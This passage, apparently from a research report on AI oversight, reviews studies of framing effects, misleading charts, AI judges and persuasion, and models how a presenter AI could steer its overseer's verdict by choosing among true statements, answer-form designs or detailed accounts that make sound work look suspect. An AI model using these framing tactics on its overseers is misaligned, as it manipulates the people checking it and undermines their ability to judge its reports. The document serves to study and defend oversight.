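After canonicalization, the gain and loss versions contain the same sentence about probability, so the only disagreement left should be the amount a model shows when it answers the same prompt twice. The 6.7% is about that size. Canonicalization works because it removes the difference before the model sees it. The instruction relies on the model to correct for the difference, which these models did only in part.

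### Consistent answers can be wrong

Most situations in the framing benchmark have no correct answer, because they omit how much the person stands to gain and how much a loss would hurt. A change of answer therefore shows that the wording influenced the model, but not which answer was better. Consistent answers also aren't necessarily good, since a model that answers "uncertain" to every question never changes its advice but is useless.

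In the code-check example, a canonical report would give both figures: 92% of flagged changes are sound and 8% are faulty. If an overseer reads it and approves all 103 flagged changes, whichever figure the presenter had started from, it is perfectly consistent but lets 8 faulty changes through. Whether that is a good policy depends on how much harm a faulty change does. Canonicalization also wouldn't reveal that a presenter had taken the figures from the hastier project.

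When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure the effect of framing by counting errors. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 short arithmetic problems for *More or Less Wrong* that compare how much time or money two people spend. The answer is always "more", "less" or "equal", and different versions of each problem put one of those words in the question or the surrounding text. They tested six models in May 2025, a larger and a smaller one from each of the GPT, Claude and Qwen families.

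For each possible answer, Shafiei and colleagues measured how often a model gave it on problems where that answer was wrong. With neutral wording, most models leaned towards "more", and the rate of wrong "more" answers ranged from 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93% for the smallest Qwen model. Putting "equal" in the prompt raised the rate of wrong "equal" answers, which had been rare, to as much as 94%. Most wordings shifted the larger models' answers less, though some of these models were still quite sensitive to "equal". Letting a model reason freely before answering helped most, while requiring it to reason in a fixed data format helped less reliably.

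A presenter can exploit this by rewording a question, without changing any figures. "Does this module have more faults than that one?" and "Does it have fewer?" require the same comparison, but a weak overseer might give different answers. The benchmark's problems came from neutral templates, so applying its results to a presenter who exploits wording is an inference.

### Reasoning and extra information

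Models that reason before they answer may resist framing better. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ge and colleagues compared 20 models on risky choices. Conversational models were sensitive to the frame, while reasoning models, in the configurations tested, were not. This seems to conflict with the advice benchmark, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which reason by default, changed about a third of their recommendations. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. In a typical risky choice, a model can calculate that a certain gain and a gamble have the same expected value under either wording. A model asked for advice about a friend's start-up has no such calculation to make, and it can always answer "uncertain".

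Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment used six models that answered directly: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3 235B, Llama 4 Maverick, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. The choices followed a classic pattern in which 600 lives are at stake. One option saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The loss version describes the first option as 400 people dying for certain. Before choosing, a model could open a limited number of cards with more information about both options, such as cost, timing and the worst case.

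The table shows how much more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording, in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

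In most models, the framing effect shrank as the models received more information, but in GPT-4o-mini it ended up larger than at the start. The smaller effect doesn't show that the other models stopped reacting to the wording. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, and under gain wording the models already chose the safe option almost every time. Any new reason to play safe could therefore raise the share of safe choices only under loss wording, which would narrow the gap even if the models still reacted to the wording. The prompt also changed format between the no-card and two-card conditions, which Chandramouli and Gernand say may account for part of the drop.

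### Misleading charts

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can misread a chart even when all its labels are correct. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* with VisDeception, a set of 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair show the same real-world data, but one uses one of eight misleading tactics, such as a truncated axis, a line chart for unconnected categories, or an upside-down vertical axis. Ten models answered the same question about each chart, without any hint that it might mislead.

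Each question has seven ordered answers, such as a range from a strong decrease to a strong increase. Mahbub and colleagues measure the model's error on each chart as the number of steps between its answer and the right one, then subtract the error on the honest chart from the error on the misleading one. If the right answer is option 3 and the model picks option 4 for the honest chart and option 6 for the misleading one, its errors are 1 and 3, so the misleading design has added 2 steps of error. The average of these differences is the model's Deception Score.

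The upside-down axis added by far the most error. It added about two steps or more in eight of the ten models, and it accounts for roughly half of GPT-4o's total. It added only 0.18 of a step for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, found that this tactic shifted the answers of all ten models tested. Truncated axes, which exaggerated differences for most people in Yang and colleagues' experiments, had milder effects on the models, adding nothing to Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 0.66 of a step to those of Qwen3-VL 8B.

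The smallest model, Qwen3-VL 2B, scored exactly zero on truncated axes because its average error was the same on honest and misleading charts. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model reads charts accurately.

Mahbub and colleagues also tried a two-step fix. One call to the model turns the image into a structured description with the data values and the range and direction of each axis. A second call answers the question from both the description and the image. The instructions for the first step don't mention deception, although the description has an optional field for warnings.

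| Model | Score from the chart alone | Score with extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.251 | 0.275 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.323 | 0.211 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.530 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.561 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.621 | 0.365 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.638 | 0.513 |

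On average, eight models improved and two got slightly worse, but some problems persisted. GPT-4o's error from upside-down axes fell only from 1.97 to 1.35, and Qwen3-VL 32B did worse on truncated axes with the extracted data than without it.

Mahbub and colleagues looked at 50 misleading charts to see why the repair worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro and not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sometimes Flash noted the upside-down axis in its description but still answered from how the chart looked. Other times it miscopied a value and reasoned from the wrong number. A presenter that drew the chart already has the data table and could give it to the overseer. The experiment did not test this, but it would avoid the copying errors, though the overseer could still ignore the table.

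### Evidence laid out for a judge

Outside charts, an AI overseer mostly reads text, and whether it catches an error can depend on what that text includes. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a collection of AI answers with errors marked by people. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not say, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, while a judge that saw the passages caught the error.

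Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Hosho, tested three AI judges on 1,100 claims that human readers had checked against a source. They scored each judge by averaging the share of bad claims it flagged and the share of good claims it left alone, so guessing earns 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the source document and 78% to 80% with it. Even the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, did worse without the source than any of the three did with it.

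Kumar and colleagues then showed the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same source in different ways as it reviewed 166 answers to questions. For one of the displays, a separate checking program used a small model to decide whether each claim in an answer follows from each sentence of the source. The researchers then gave the judge a text version of the program's evidence graph, which links claims to the sentences that support or contradict them.

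| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Only the sentences closest to each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Numbered sentences, with a citation required for each complaint | about 92% | 2.88 |
| Evidence graph as text | 97.9% | about 18 |

The graph helped the judge find slightly more errors but multiplied its false alarms by 5.5. The program that built such graphs used them well. On a larger set of 390 answers, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with the language model's 91.5%, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. This fits Larkin and Simon's account of diagrams, since the program had rules for reading the graph, while the language model apparently treated many of the links as reasons to report an error.

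Numbering the sentences and asking for a citation removed about one false alarm in seven. It also lowered the share of errors found by half a percentage point, the smallest drop among the improvements.

Asking the judge to restate the source before giving a verdict lowered its accuracy on summaries of long documents from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. Accuracy fell further in a control where the judge restated the grading instructions at the same length, so the harm may come from the extra text rather than from restating the source. A similar step for charts, extracting the numbers first, helped most models. This may be because extraction turns a picture into numbers a model can use, while a restatement only gives it a second version of text it could already read.

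Extra material can make a judge less accurate even when it is correct and relevant. When the judge checked news summaries against the original article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When it also had a good human-written summary, it wrongly flagged 70%. The judge seems to have treated true sentences as unsupported because the human summary did not mention them. However, a reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer.

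These results come mainly from one judge, and Kumar and colleagues say the results were hard to predict. They wrote down 83 testable predictions in advance and tested 81, of which 32 met the standard they had set.

### Telling flaws apart and wanting to reject

A judge that flags more of everything will find more errors, as happened with the evidence graph. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates this tendency to flag from skill at spotting flaws. Discrimination (d′, or "d-prime") is how well a judge tells flawed work from sound work. The criterion (c) is how much evidence of a flaw the judge needs before it rejects something. A negative c means that it rejects readily.

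Both come from two rates, the share of flawed work that the judge rejects (H) and the share of sound work that it rejects (F). A function called z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% becomes about −1 and 98% becomes about 2. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Suppose three AI reviewers each judge 100 faulty and 100 sound code changes. The last two columns are rounded to whole numbers.

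| Reviewer | Faulty changes rejected | Sound changes rejected | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2 | 0 |
| B | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2 | −1 |
| C | 93 | 7 | 93% | 3 | 0 |

B makes more mistakes than A only because it rejects more readily. It is just as good at telling the two kinds of change apart, and it would perform like A if it required stronger evidence before rejecting. C is better at telling them apart, so A could not match it by changing its standard of proof. The percentage of correct verdicts doesn't show this, and someone who saw only that column might needlessly replace B with a more capable model.

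Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used these measures to test what happens when a report describes how carefully its author worked. Five AI overseers judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In each task the user had several requirements, and the recommended restaurant either met them all or broke one. The overseer saw customer reviews, which always included the one exposing any violation. The researchers varied only the account of the assistant's work. Overseers saw either no account, a four-step summary, a detailed walk through each requirement, or the same walk with an added claim to have double-checked a requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, that claim was false and concerned the requirement the restaurant broke.

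One might expect a confident account of careful checking to lull the overseer. It did the opposite.

| Account of the work | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim to have double-checked | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

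The overseers caught nearly every error throughout, but the more detail they read, the more sound work they rejected. Their ability to tell sound work from flawed work (d′) did not fall. Accuracy dropped entirely because their criterion shifted, making them more willing to reject work. The exact values of d′ are less certain than the rise in false alarms, because d′ is very sensitive to small changes in a rate close to 100%.

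Qwen3-Next-80B's rejection rate for sound recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 22% to 30%, a change that could be due to chance. Qwen's stated confidence didn't help identify these errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected sound work and 94.9 when it correctly accepted it.

In the version behind these figures, the reviews were not labeled with the restaurant's name. About 60% of the stated reasons for false alarms were complaints that the overseer could not match a review to a restaurant. When Chen and colleagues added the name to each review, those complaints disappeared, and Qwen's false alarms under the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65%. The label makes clear what a review is about, as a clear denominator does for a number. Even with labels, more detail led the three more susceptible overseers to reject sound work more often.

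Whether the detailed account is worth using depends on the base rate of errors. Chen and colleagues calculate that for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, it prevents 7 missed errors and adds 105 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. In the codebase from the earlier example, only 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty. If the same rates held there, the detailed account would prevent 0.14 missed faults and add about 208 false alarms, so a missed fault would have to be roughly 1,500 times as harmful as a false alarm.

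The overseers could always see the review that exposed the error, so the experiment can't show whether a detailed account would help a presenter hide a flaw when such a review is missing or buried. It does suggest that a presenter might get an overseer to reject sound work, such as a correct report from a rival system, by surrounding it with a long and accurate account of how carefully someone had checked it. Chen and colleagues produced their accounts from fixed templates, and nobody has yet let an AI system tailor one to a particular overseer in this set-up.

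## Which true formats would a misleading presenter choose?

An AI system that aims at a particular verdict can push its overseer toward it without stating a false number, by choosing whichever accurate way of presenting its evidence will move the overseer furthest. A simple model shows how much influence this choice gives the system.

Let F be the set of true statements the presenter could make, and let b(f) be the probability of a fault that the overseer settles on after reading statement f. A presenter that wants the change blocked picks the statement with the highest b(f), and one that wants it approved picks the lowest. Then

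gap = highest b(f) − lowest b(f)

The gap measures how far a presenter can move this overseer without lying. It is zero for an ideal Bayesian who already knows the full table of counts, because they learn nothing new from any sentence taken from it. Without the full table, even a perfect reasoner has to guess any rate that the report leaves out.

### The code check again

All five statements below are true of the code check. The middle column is an assumption about what a hurried overseer might conclude after learning that the check flagged a change.

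| True statement | Hurried reading of the chance of a fault | Helps a presenter who wants the change |
|---|---|---|
| The check is right on 90.3% of changes | 90% | Blocked |
| The check catches 80% of faults | 80% | Blocked |
| A flagged change is about 35 times as likely to be faulty as an unflagged one | High, perhaps 35% | Blocked |
| 8 of 103 flagged changes are faulty | 8% | Approved |
| 92% of flags are false alarms | 8% | Approved |

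For this reader the gap is about 82 percentage points. The 90.3% sounds the most impressive but is the least informative. It counts 903 correct verdicts, but in 895 of them the check left a sound change alone. A check that never flagged anything would be right on 99% of changes. The "35 times" compares the 7.8% of flagged changes that are faulty with the 0.2% of unflagged changes that are. A reader who assumes that unflagged changes are faulty at the average rate of 1% will conclude that 35% of flagged changes are faulty.

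The last two statements both lead to the correct probability, 7.8%. If the project blocks only changes that are more likely faulty than not, a presenter who wants approval can use either one. If the project instead blocks anything with more than a 5% chance of a fault, the correct figure leads to a block, and a presenter who wants approval has to lower the overseer's estimate. The presenter could truthfully write that only 8 in 1,000 changes are both flagged and faulty. A reader who mistakes this for the predictive value will put the chance of a fault at 0.8%. Some of Chapman and Liu's students divided by the wrong total in the same way. With the sixth statement, the gap grows to nearly 90 points.

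Adding a true statement to the set can widen the gap but never narrow it, so a presenter that can choose from hundreds of accurate sentences, or can also draw a chart with a truncated axis, is at least as dangerous as one limited to five of those sentences. If the set contains only one statement, the gap is zero by definition, even if every reader misunderstands it. A small gap therefore shows that the presenter has little control over the overseer's conclusion, which may still be wrong.

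Readers also respond differently to the same numbers. Gigerenzer, in *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, reports that German doctors' estimates for the mammogram problem ranged from 1% to 90%. A misleading presenter that knows only how the average reader responds will sometimes fail to pick the sentence that would most mislead its actual reader.

### DNA matches in two wordings

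Jonathan Koehler, a former consultant to the defence in O. J. Simpson's criminal trial, tested this kind of choice on mock jurors in the 1990s. They all read about the same DNA match, but one group was given the chance that the suspect would match by coincidence, as a percentage, and the other was told how many other people would match, such as 1 in 1,000. Times Higher Education reported that 56% of the first group thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source of the DNA, compared with 10% of the second. Many in the second group put the chance that the defendant was the source below 1%, according to Newswise's *Conviction or Acquittal?* (1998), a press release from Koehler's university. Koehler expected prosecutors to prefer the first wording and defence lawyers the second.

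*When Are People Persuaded by DNA Match Statistics?* (2001) reports three experiments. In one, mock jurors read about the stain on Monica Lewinsky's dress. Some read that President Clinton had a 0.1% chance of matching it if he was not the source. Others read that 1 in 1,000 people in Washington who were not the source would also match. The first group thought it more likely that the stain was Clinton's.

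One of these wordings gives a percentage about a suspect and the other gives a frequency about a population, so they differ in two ways. Koehler's next experiment therefore tested all four combinations and added a group that read both original wordings. Estimates were highest for the percentage about the suspect, lowest for the frequency about the population, and in between for the group that read both. The third experiment compared match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. The wording mattered less as the profile became rarer, and jurors responded to 1 in a million and 1 in a billion in much the same way.

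It is hard to say which group the wording misled, because the right answer depends on how many other people could have left the blood. But both groups read about the same case, so the same person can't be both almost certain and very unlikely to be the source.

Koehler and Macchi (2004), in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, proposed an explanation called exemplar cuing, in which people take an unlikely event more seriously when they can easily imagine an example of it, here another person whose DNA would match. On this theory, a description prompts such examples only if it refers to a group of people large enough to contain at least one match. Their mock jurors read that a murderer lived in either a town of 500 or a city of 5 million, and that the match had a 1 in 100,000 probability. At that rate, the expected number of matching people is 0.005 in the town and 50 in the city.

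*Comments on "Getting Scarred and Winning Lotteries"* (Koehler and Macchi, 2009) sets out all eight versions and reports that the results fitted the theory. The theory predicted that the evidence would seem weaker only in the two versions that mentioned "people" in the large city. A larger city should make jurors less sure, because more people could have left the blood. But every juror had learned the size of the city, so it should not have mattered whether the sentence mentioned those people. Replacing 0.001% with "1 in 100,000" had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

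Their second experiment found that a prosecutor could also benefit from stating the match rate with a fraction of a person. Jurors who read a rate such as "0.1 out of 100" instead of "1 out of 1,000" found the evidence more impressive on all the main measures, presumably because people can't picture a tenth of a person.

Other psychologists doubt the theory. In *Getting Scarred and Winning Lotteries* (2007), Newell, Mitchell and Hayes varied the statistics in stories about a lottery, a game show, a vaccine and laser surgery. They found that frequencies made outcomes easier to imagine whether or not the group was large enough to contain an example. Koehler and Macchi replied that the stories were about a single target, such as the one ticket you might buy, and that a 1% chance is too high to test a theory about very rare events. The dispute matters for predicting which wording will work, but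 on both accounts the wording changes what people believe.

The wording can also affect how much weight people give to later evidence. *'The Innocent v The Fickle Few'* (2020) describes a study in which jurors read about a DNA match and then read evidence against it. The contrary evidence significantly reduced judgments of guilt when the wording had prompted jurors to imagine other matches, even when that evidence was objectively as strong as the match. An overseer who has read a description of a flag in the prosecutor's style might likewise discount a later test showing the code is sound, though the study had no AI presenter.

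### What happened in court

Real jurors hear more than one sentence of evidence. In the unusually realistic mock trial described in *Statistics in the Jury Box*, 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware watched a 70-minute video about a bank robbery, then deliberated in 60 juries of eight. In the video, an FBI analyst testified that a DNA match excluded 99.98% of white men, and agreed on cross-examination that this left six men in the area. A defence expert, who also counted near matches, said it left about 57.

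Most jurors accepted the defence expert's criticism despite the 99.98% figure, and errors that helped the defence were more common than errors that helped the prosecution. However, every jury heard both sides' numbers, so the experiment can't show what effect the percentage would have had alone. The rise from six men to 57 also came from a looser definition of a match, which changed the evidence as well as its format.

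In an Australian murder case, the courts had to decide whether an accurate format can be unfair. A prosecution expert said that 1 in 1,600 people would share the DNA profile of a hair found on the victim's thumbnail, and then that 99.9% of people would not. The Legal Aid Commission's *Appellant's Submissions* (2011) argued that since the percentage repeated the ratio, it gave the jury nothing new, and any risk that jurors would overvalue it was a reason to exclude it. The majority in the state appeal court had also treated the two figures as equivalent, but saw this as no reason to exclude the percentage. Justice Simpson wrote that if two formulations are accurate and equivalent, there is no reason to prefer either. The dissenting judge thought that the percentage led jurors to round up to 100 without noticing.

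In *Aytugrul v The Queen* (2012), the High Court of Australia dismissed the appeal and held that nobody had proved the facts needed for a general rule against such percentages. According to the court's summary, *Yusuf Aytugrul v The Queen* (2012), the percentage was admissible because the jury also had the equivalent ratio and an explanation of how the two were related.

The lawyers and judge struggled with the conversion themselves. The trial judge told the jury that the figure was 99.99%, which would mean 1 person in 10,000. Defence counsel suggested that a football crowd of 16,000 might contain 100 matches, when the average would be 10. The choice of population mattered far more than the choice of format. The defendant and most of the victim's acquaintances were Turkish, and both the defence expert and a second prosecution expert thought the profile was much more common among Turkish people,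 at around 1 in 50 to 1 in 100.

### Patients who might be violent

Frequencies weakened an accusation in the DNA experiments, but they had the opposite effect on clinicians who judged psychiatric patients. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent case summaries to forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, and 409 replied. Clinicians saw a patient as much more dangerous when they read the risk as a frequency than when they read a comparable probability. In one comparison, they were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if "20 out of 100 patients" like him would be violent than if he was "20% likely" to be. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the more frightening images that frequencies bring to mind.

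But when the clinicians had to estimate the risk themselves, those who answered on a frequency scale gave lower estimates on average than those who answered on a probability scale. Clinicians also gave lower estimates when the scale offered more options among small probabilities. So a presenter can influence an overseer through the design of the answer form as well as through the report. For example, it could collect a low estimate on a finely divided scale and later quote that estimate as the expert's own view.

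The effect may not hold for all professionals. *Communicating Violence Risk* (2002) surveyed 226 experienced clinical psychologists and found that both frequencies and vivid descriptions of the violence led to more cautious decisions, but only among those who worked in forensic facilities. In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the wordings in advance. We can only infer that an AI system could influence its overseer's decisions in the same way, but a system that could test wordings on many readers would have an advantage the researchers did not use.

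### Relative benefits and absolute harms

A presenter who compares two options can also choose how to express the difference. An absolute difference subtracts one risk from the other, while a relative difference divides that figure by the starting risk. In the trials of breast-cancer screening that Gigerenzer cites, 4 of every 1,000 women who were not screened died of the disease within about ten years, compared with 3 of every 1,000 who were. Screening therefore lowered the risk by 1 in 1,000 in absolute terms, or by 25% in relative terms. When he asked a group of Swiss gynaecologists what the 25% meant, their answers ranged from 1 woman in 1,000 to 750 in 1,000.

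Mismatched framing means giving benefits in one unit and harms in another. Gigerenzer found that cancer brochures often state the benefit of screening as a relative risk and the harms, if they mention any, as absolute risks. A reader might learn that screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by 25% and that the radiation gives 1 woman in 1,000 cancer. The benefit looks 250 times as large as the harm, but each affects 1 woman in 1,000. A death is worse than a cancer that doctors may cure, but the reader can only weigh the two after seeing them on the same scale.

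The same trick works with the code check. Suppose a project has to decide whether to block every change that the check flags.

| Purpose | True statement |
|---|---|
| To get the check adopted | It cuts the number of faults that get through by 80%, and wrongly holds up only 9.5% of changes |
| To get it rejected | It prevents a fault in only 0.8% of changes, and 92% of the changes it holds up are sound |
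| To show both effects in one unit | For every 1,000 changes, it stops 8 faulty ones and 95 sound ones |

The last row makes the trade-off visible, at about 12 sound changes held up for each fault stopped.

Most experiments on formats show what would happen if someone chose a misleading one, but Gigerenzer's column gives some evidence that people do choose them. He writes that representatives of some health organisations told him their aim was compliance, not comprehension. Two officials at the US National Cancer Institute praised his methods but said they would not adopt them, because reporting a benefit as 0.1% instead of 25% would make poor headlines before an election. In Germany, the 25% figure helped persuade parliament to give women aged 50 to 69 free access to screening. These are one campaigner's recollections, but they describe presenters who understood the clearer format and rejected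 it because it was clearer.

### When the clear format is the misleading one

Requiring an AI system to present probabilities as frequencies would not by itself stop it from misleading readers, even though researchers who want to help readers often recommend that format. A defence lawyer would choose frequencies to make a DNA match seem weak, and someone who wanted a patient detained would choose them to make him seem dangerous. The direction of the effect depends on whom the reader pictures. "1 in 1,000" brings to mind innocent people who also match in the DNA case and victims in the patient's case.

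Koehler's and Slovic's results don't contradict the finding that natural frequencies make a predictive value easier to calculate, because most of the counts in these experiments are single risks, not natural frequencies. The results concern how people feel about a number once they have it. But the same format can affect both calculation and feeling. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer recommend telling a court how many people would match, which is also the description most likely to make jurors imagine someone else as the source.

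A presenter could exploit this with the code check while using only accurate counts. Over 100,000 changes at the same rates, the check would flag 800 faulty changes and 9,500 sound ones. A presenter that wants a flagged change blocked might write about the 800 faulty changes, each of which could have reached a customer, while one that wants it approved might write about the 9,500 sound changes, each of which is a colleague's work held up for nothing. Both descriptions are easy to understand, and nobody has measured how much either would influence a reviewer.

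A format's difficulty is no safer a guide to whether a misleading presenter would choose it. Students in a study by Schulz and colleagues thought a test was more accurate when they read about it in likelihood ratios, the format they found harder.

### What economists assume about the reader

Economists have studied presenters with a stake in the reader's decision. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can withhold that information but cannot lie. He showed that a sufficiently sceptical buyer will still learn the truth.

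Suppose a presenter wants a flagged change approved and knows the flag's predictive value, which is equally likely to be 8%, 30% or 80%. It can prove the figure or say nothing. If it said nothing in all three cases, the overseer would assume the average, about 39%, so a presenter whose figure is 8% would do better to reveal it. Silence would then mean 30% or 80%, an average of 55%, so a presenter whose figure is 30% would reveal it too. That leaves only the 80% case, and the overseer can treat silence as proof of it.

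An overseer could apply the same scepticism to formats. On reading that the check is right on 90.3% of changes, they could ask why the report omits the predictive value, and assume whichever value least suits the presenter. To do this, they have to know that the presenter has the predictive value, that it differs from accuracy, and which verdict the presenter is after. The last may be the hardest to know when the presenter is an AI system. A seller always wants to sell, but an overseer who can't tell whether the system is pushing for a block or an approval doesn't know in which direction to be sceptical. Scepticism also penalises an honest system that chose a poor format.

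The presenter in Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) instead chooses in advance what evidence to produce, and must then report the result truthfully to a reader who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. In their main example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Without an investigation, she would convict nobody. The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows exactly how the investigation works and that half of them are innocent.

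Even an ideal overseer is therefore vulnerable to a presenter that designs the tests, and no rule about formats would help. But the prosecutor's influence is limited, because a Bayesian's beliefs must average out to the base rate. Here, 60 defendants at 50% and 40 at zero average 30%. In the code check, 103 flagged changes at 7.8% and 897 unflagged ones at 0.2% add up to the 10 faults that exist. A reader who mistakes the 90.3% accuracy for the chance that a flagged change is faulty expects about 93 faults among the flagged changes alone. Misreading a format can raise a reader's average belief above the base rate, which evidence cannot do to a Bayesian.

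*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2022), by Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang, extends the theory to readers who make mistakes. Their method covers many kinds of updating errors, including giving too little weight to the base rate. For example, suppose the judge uses the square root of the correct starting odds, which pulls them towards even. The prosecutor can now choose an investigation that incriminates about 65% of the innocent, and the judge will convict 76 of the 100 defendants, 46 of them innocent. Other mistakes can make a reader harder to persuade.

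Their method requires that the reader's mistake depend only on the starting probability and on what a correct reasoner would conclude from the evidence. Two equivalent descriptions of one DNA match must then leave the reader with the same belief, right or wrong, so the theory cannot account for Koehler's result. In the model of format choice, b(f) depends on the wording. Economists can predict what a presenter would do once they know b(f), but the only way to find b(f) for a given overseer is to show them the statements and ask what they believe.

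## What do persuasive AI systems do with facts and figures?

If the model of format choice is right, a presenter that wants a particular verdict will pick whichever true statement moves its reader furthest toward it. The main experiments on AI persuasion test this only indirectly, because none of them changes the format of a number while keeping its content the same. Researchers told AI systems to change people's minds, let them write largely freely, and examined the messages. The most persuasive systems filled their messages with factual claims, many of them false.

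### More claims, more persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, exchanged text messages with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The model was told to argue for one side. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

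Each model also received one of eight randomly chosen instructions on how to persuade, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or concentrating on facts and evidence. The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

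The researchers then counted 466,769 fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.76, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.99. Across all randomised conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion. But the researchers had randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else that varied with the instructions could explain part of the link.

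Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share was lower when models were instructed to use facts and evidence. Under that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. A person who talked to it therefore read roughly twice as many true claims and four times as many false ones as under the other instructions.

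Hackenburg and colleagues found the same trade-off in most of the model changes they tested. This table gives persuasion in points on the 100-point scale and accuracy in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models send whichever reply another model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
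| Llama models learn to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| The largest Llama model has instructions to invent facts, not just to use facts | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the false claims were not what changed people's minds. This fits another analysis, in which conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than conditions with the same total number of claims but fewer false ones. Falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, an overseer who removed every false claim from a report would leave much of its persuasive force intact.

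### Why expert humans lost

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against human persuaders. The AI systems beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional fundraisers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours on research.

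The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still led them by 4.1 points. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

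This is better evidence than the 2025 correlation because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. But shorter replies also have less room for explanation and courtesy, so the test does not isolate the effect of claims. Still, persuasion correlated more closely with the number of claims than with the number of words. In a comparison of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion between groups, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

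Listeners were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also had little time to check. Conversations lasted about 14 minutes, so an overseer who received 37 claims in that time would have about 23 seconds for each.

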